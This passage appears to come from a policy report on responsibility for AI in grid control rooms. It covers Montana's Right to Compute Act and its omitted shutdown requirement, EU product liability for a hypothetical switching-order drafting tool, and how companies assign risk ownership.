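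An earlier, stricter version of the Montana Legislature's bill would have required operators to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a fallback plan every year. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which supports such laws, says the Montana law includes a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but the enacted text contains neither. The same piece reports that Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina were considering similar bills in 2026, so the details matter outside Montana.

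The Act also makes it harder for the state to fill the gap. Any rule that restricts the lawful use of computing, and so infringes on rights to property and free expression, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The Act counts a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest, but a rule requiring tests before use would be easier to challenge. Local officials are already hesitating to regulate data centres. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes a county commission chair on regulating a proposed 5,000-acre site: "We don't know what we have the power to do."

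### Product liability

Liability law gives the companies that may have to pay for damage a reason to assess a deployment, though it does not assign the task to anyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that customers use online. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

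Suppose a crew member dies because the drafting tool left out the earthing step. The family could claim against the integrator, which made the tool, and against the developer if a defect in its model made the tool defective. Neither company could exclude its liability to the family by contract. The dispatcher's failure to notice the omission would not reduce it, although the integrator might recover some of the compensation from the distributor.

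A distributor that only uses a finished tool is not liable as its manufacturer, but it may be liable under national negligence or workplace safety law. A distributor whose engineers built the tool for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

A statement of assumptions would help a court decide how safe a person was entitled to expect the tool to be. It would not be a complete defence, because under the directive's recitals warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. Suppliers therefore have a reason to test their assumptions as well as list them.

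The directive gives suppliers a stronger reason to protect the crew than to prevent blackouts, because it would probably not cover most of the $100 million cost of a wide blackout. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as a shop's missed sales, or damage to property used only for professional purposes.

According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. All three companies in the control-room example could be such defendants, so the rule gives none of them an advantage over the others.

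### Responsibility within a company

Even when a company accepts the duty, each department may assume that another is doing the work. The October 2026 report from the European Commission addresses this problem within AI developers. The EU's code of practice requires developers to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people who oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks. The report compares these measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

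The code covers only systemic risk, so it does not require a developer to make anyone responsible for wrong switching orders. A distributor could still divide responsibility the way the code does. The control-room manager would be responsible for the risk, and the engineers who maintain the interlocks would monitor it. Someone who does not report to the manager would check the assessment. The board would have to decide how often a blackout affecting half a million customers is acceptable, within any limit the regulator sets.
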